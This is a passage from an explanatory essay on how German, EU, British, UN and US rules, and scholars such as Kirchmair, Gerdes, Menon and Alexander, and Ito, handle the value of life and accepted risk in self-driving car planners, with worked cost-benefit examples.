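The Ethics Commission tries to reconcile these positions by comparing programming that minimises casualties to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows in advance who they will be, so everyone has reason to accept it because it lowers their own risk. The programming could be justified in the same way if it reduced every road user's risk equally. The members could not agree on what the car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them.

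A uniform value of life can fail the vaccination test. Suppose there are equal numbers of pedestrians and people in cars, and engineers compare two versions of the software:

| Yearly deaths per million people | Current traffic | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Pedestrians | 10 | 8 | 11 |

Version A lowers everyone's risk by 20 per cent. Version B saves more lives in total but makes walking more dangerous. A planner that gives every life the same value, V, and minimises the total cost would prefer version B, other things being equal. Valuing every life equally therefore does not guarantee that each person benefits.

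### What German law kept

Germany turned part of this into law in July 2021. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) translates the relevant section, which requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm, gives human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable, and does not provide for weighting people by personal characteristics.

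Germany's parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims, so the law neither requires nor expressly forbids a planner that steers towards one person instead of three. Most German legal scholars nevertheless think the constitutional guarantee of human dignity rules out such a planner.

A decree of June 2022 added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative said the company's cars would put their occupants first. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people, it must not treat those people's protection as less important. A planner that valued a passenger at €10 million and a pedestrian at €5 million would break this rule, but swapping the two values would apparently be legal, because the rule protects only people outside the car.

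The ban on weighting people by personal characteristics is easier to apply to a hard-coded planner than to a trained one. An inspector can search a cost function for a term that depends on age, such as the rankings in Ethical Valence Theory. A policy trained on camera images could brake later for children because few appeared in its training data. The law prohibits a system that "provides for" weighting, and it is unclear whether that covers a difference nobody intended. Testers could look for such differences by running pairs of simulated scenes in which only the pedestrian's age changes and comparing where the car stops.

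Even a planner that complies with the law may need to treat children differently in everyday driving. Children are more likely to run into the road, so a planner with the same V for everyone should slow down more for them, because a collision is more likely and not because their V is higher. With a trained policy, it would be hard to tell which of these was the reason for slowing down.

Kirchmair thinks the law leaves manufacturers too much freedom, and argues that programmers need much more precise rules than human drivers do. Kirchmair wants to "put numbers in the law" on how many people a car should save. If a car must hit either a group of three people or one other person, someone who did not know which of the four they would be would have a 75 per cent chance of dying if it hit the group and a 25 per cent chance if it hit the one person. On this argument, everyone has reason to agree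 in advance to protect the larger group. The argument works less well for ordinary risks, because people know whether they usually walk or ride.

### The EU's target for deaths per hour

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Like German law, it bans weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable, and it forbids a car from putting its occupants ahead of people outside. The car's strategy for avoiding or softening a crash should also account for each road user's vulnerability. A planner may therefore leave more room for a cyclist than for a lorry, as the Munich planner does when it estimates harm.

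The manufacturer must document that the system is free of "unreasonable safety risks" to its occupants and other road users. Officials assess that evidence against traffic scenarios, examine how the company manages safety, and receive data from cars in use. They can approve a trained policy without identifying a value of life in it, because the evidence concerns the car's performance and the company's procedures.

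A note in the regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify a different measure. The target is a tenth of the fatal accident rate that Mobileye's engineers attributed to American drivers. It limits total risk but does not set how much risk a car may take to save time.

Suppose a car causes 0.9 deaths per 10 million hours. Driving slightly slower would cut that to 0.6 but add 72 seconds to each hour. At $20 an hour, the delay costs $0.40, so the break-even value of life is

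$0.40 ÷ 0.3 in 10 million = $13.3 million

A planner using the American value of $14.2 million would slow down and one using the British value of about $3.3 million would not, but both would meet the target. A company that published only its death rate would not reveal which choice it had made.

The regulation was first designed for small fleets, with a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting that limit, starting with cars that park themselves. It adds technical requirements for these cars because they operate at very low speed in parking areas. Parking is one of the easiest situations in which to accept a strict limit on risk, since a few seconds of delay matter little.

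### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act defines "safely" as driving to an acceptably safe standard and "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. Ministers must describe what is acceptable in a statement of safety principles, written with the aim of making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and making roads safer overall.

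This standard is stricter than requiring the car to match the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It governs behaviour, so it applies equally to hard-coded and trained planners. But careful drivers differ in how much they slow down for a parked bus, and the Act does not specify which of them the car should match. The government could settle this in the principles with a number, a set of tests or a description of good driving. It called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

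An authorised company is responsible for making sure that its cars continue to meet the standard. It commits an offence if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information that matters. The withheld information could include test results that might count against the company in front of a jury.

The Act has no counterpart to the German and EU bans on weighting people. The Law Commission, whose 2022 report led to the Act, had recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024).

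Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should be safer than human drivers but think this is not enough. In one of their hypothetical examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Comparing death rates can also make driving software look safer than it is. A fleet might have 10 per cent fewer deaths than older cars only because it has automatic emergency braking, while its driving software makes each car more dangerous than the same car with a human driver.

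Comparing death rates also takes a long time, as Mobileye's engineers argued. Koopman and Widen give a British rate of one death per 192 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 576 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower.

### Numerical limits in UN rules

Britain, the EU and many other countries apply vehicle regulations developed through the United Nations. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver is ready to take over. It shows how a regulator can set a limit on behaviour without inspecting the software. When a slower vehicle cuts in after visibly drifting towards the lane, the automated car must avoid hitting it if

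time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

The formula assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s² and allows 0.35 seconds for the brakes to take effect. At a closing speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is 1.18 seconds, or about 12 metres. At that speed, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle that enters its lane 15 metres ahead, but this particular requirement does not apply if the vehicle enters 10 metres ahead.

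A tester can check this on a track for both hard-coded and trained planners. But like Mobileye's safe gap, the limit requires no extra caution in cases it doesn't cover.

The UN has also drafted broader rules for automated driving systems, which combine a manufacturer's safety case with audits, tests and monitoring of cars in use. In March 2026 the European Commission still described the UN framework as "evolving".

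### The question American guidance dropped

In its 2016 guidance, the US government asked developers to consider ethics, including how their cars resolve conflicts between safety, mobility and obeying the law. It dropped the request from the 2017 version. Goodall pointed out the removal that year and predicted that industry would set any specific ethical standards.

The guidance was voluntary in both years, so a company could have ignored the question. But an answer would have given outsiders something to compare with the car's driving. Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on moral dilemmas in 2023. Arizona, for example, requires a driverless car to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its system fails, but that requirement doesn't cover how much risk the car takes while working properly.

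American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator acts mainly after a defect appears, often through a recall. Nobody has to justify a planner's ordinary risk tolerance to the regulator before the car goes on sale.

### Does the duty of care settle the trade-off?

The Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, whose group built the hidden-crosswalk controller, thinks existing law answers most of these questions. In an interview with Stanford HAI, he describes work with Ford on a "social contract" found in traffic laws, court decisions and judges' instructions to juries. Drivers owe a duty of care to other road users and should obey traffic law unless they must break it to avoid a collision.

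If a cyclist swerves in front of the car, the car should do everything it physically can to miss the cyclist without endangering anyone else. It may cross a double yellow line if the other lane is empty. It may not swerve into an oncoming car, even if the planner predicts less total harm, because the people in that car did nothing to create the conflict. Gerdes thinks that no car could make that prediction reliably, and that a manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would face significant liability.

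This is close to the German rule that people who create a mobility risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved. It also rules out copying drivers who speed. Some developers want their cars to match the surrounding traffic, but Gerdes sees no legal basis for that.

In emergencies, this is a clearer guide than a sum of penalties, but it works less well when nobody has broken a rule. Gerdes reduces the duty of care to a few requirements, such as a safe following distance and a "reasonable and prudent speed". Gerdes expects engineers to turn these into margins around the car, but someone still has to choose how large the margins are.

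Goodall gives examples of how much room the law leaves. France requires drivers to keep a gap of two seconds or enough to avoid a crash, but a car that keeps four seconds is also legal and exposes its passengers to less risk. A car 1.8 metres wide can move 1.7 metres sideways within a 3.5-metre lane. Its position determines how close it comes to a cyclist on one side and oncoming traffic on the other.

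Applying the duty of care also means putting a value on life, which Gerdes wants to avoid. A court that used Judge Hand's negligence formula to decide whether passing a parked bus at 50 km/h was reasonable would need a figure for the harm a collision would cause. Gerdes's group had to assign points to yielding and progress before its controller could choose a speed. The law can rule out some trade-offs, such as speeding to save time, but it still leaves many lawful speeds to choose from.

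### Writing the accepted risk into a safety case

A company could use a safety case to explain how it chose among those lawful options. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers break a broad claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each, so a regulator can challenge a specific step. *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, by Menon and Alexander, extends this method to ethical choices.

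They start from the British requirement to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable". British safety regulators usually take this to mean that a precaution is necessary unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the parked bus example, with British values for both life and time, slowing down narrowly fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, because it breaks even only if a life is valued at $4.0 million, and the official value is $3.3 million. But the car should still slow down if a cost has to be at least twice the benefit to count as grossly disproportionate.

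Menon and Alexander point out that several designs can satisfy this requirement while distributing risk differently. They describe ten "risk profiles" that a developer might follow. One aims for equal improvement for everyone, and another reduces the highest risks first until the outcomes are similar. Suppose pedestrians face 60 units of risk and passengers face 30, and a redesign can remove 30 units in total. The first profile lowers the risks to 45 and 15, while the second lowers the pedestrians' risk to 30 and leaves the passengers' risk unchanged. Because the total is 60 in both cases, a company that reports only the total doesn't show how it distributed the risk.

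Developers using their template must define the car's ethical requirements, show that these fit the law and social norms where it will drive, translate them into design requirements, and provide evidence that the car meets them. Developers must also look for later behaviour that conflicts with the requirements, including by comparing what the car might learn with what they hard-coded at the start.

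Menon and Alexander do not prescribe a value of life, but a company could use their structure to state one. The arguments for the two designs might look like this:

| Part of the argument | Hard-coded value | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted risk | The planner uses a V of $14.2 million | In scenes with known risks, the policy's choices imply a value of at least $14.2 million |
| Equal treatment | V is the same for everyone | Changing only a person's age or sex does not change the driving |
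| Main evidence | The code, and tests of the planner's probabilities | Many simulated scenes, and proof that they resemble real roads |
| When to check again | After a change to the code or the predictions | After every round of retraining |

Testers might try the trained policy on 3,000 scenes in which slowing down is worthwhile at $14.2 million per life. If the car slowed enough in all of them, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar scenes. They would learn little about how it handles scenes unlike those in the test, such as a bus stop hidden by a hedge. The hard-coded planner needs testing too, since its probabilities could be wrong even if V is correct.

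The template does not exclude selfish motives. A developer could prioritise passengers to attract customers, provided it said so and justified the result. Menon and Alexander allow this deliberately because they want the document to record the real reasons for a design. They also argue that developers should tell the public about ethically motivated trade-offs so that people can give informed consent to the risk. But a pedestrian who reads the safety case and objects still has to cross the road, and so needs a regulator with the power to reject the trade-off.

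### Should the authorities pay?

Keiichi Ito proposes that a public authority could also bear responsibility when a level of risk it accepted leads to a death. The argument concerns "permitted risk", a German legal doctrine under which society tolerates some dangerous activities because they are useful. The paper's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

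Ito finds the doctrine unbalanced when applied to driving, because society accepts the danger of cars for its own benefit while individual drivers bear almost all the blame when someone is hurt. Ito considers this untenable when no driver's judgement contributed to the crash. Ito would treat such accidents as legally justified even without a statute to that effect, and shift liability to the public authorities that approve and supervise the technology. Manufacturers would pay into a fund, as in compensation schemes for nuclear accidents.

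Existing German rules make the keeper of a vehicle liable for harm even when the keeper is not at fault (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, 2026). The Ethics Commission wanted accountability to move from drivers to manufacturers and operators, and to the bodies that make decisions about infrastructure, policy and law. Ito's proposal goes further and would make public authorities the main liable party.

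The strongest reason to hold an authority responsible for deaths is that it would then have to look closely at the trade-off between safety and journey time before approving a car. It might also become too cautious, since it would be responsible for every death but gain little from shorter journeys.

The effect on manufacturers would depend on how the fund set its fees. With a flat fee, a company would save nothing by making its cars safer. If the fee were the expected number of deaths multiplied by the official American value of life, a fleet with Britain's average death rate of 4.7 per billion miles would pay about 6.7 cents a mile, and halving its death rate would save 3.3 cents a mile. The company would then have a financial reason to make its cars slow down wherever the official value justified it, whether its engineers wrote that value into the planner or trained the car to drive that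 way.
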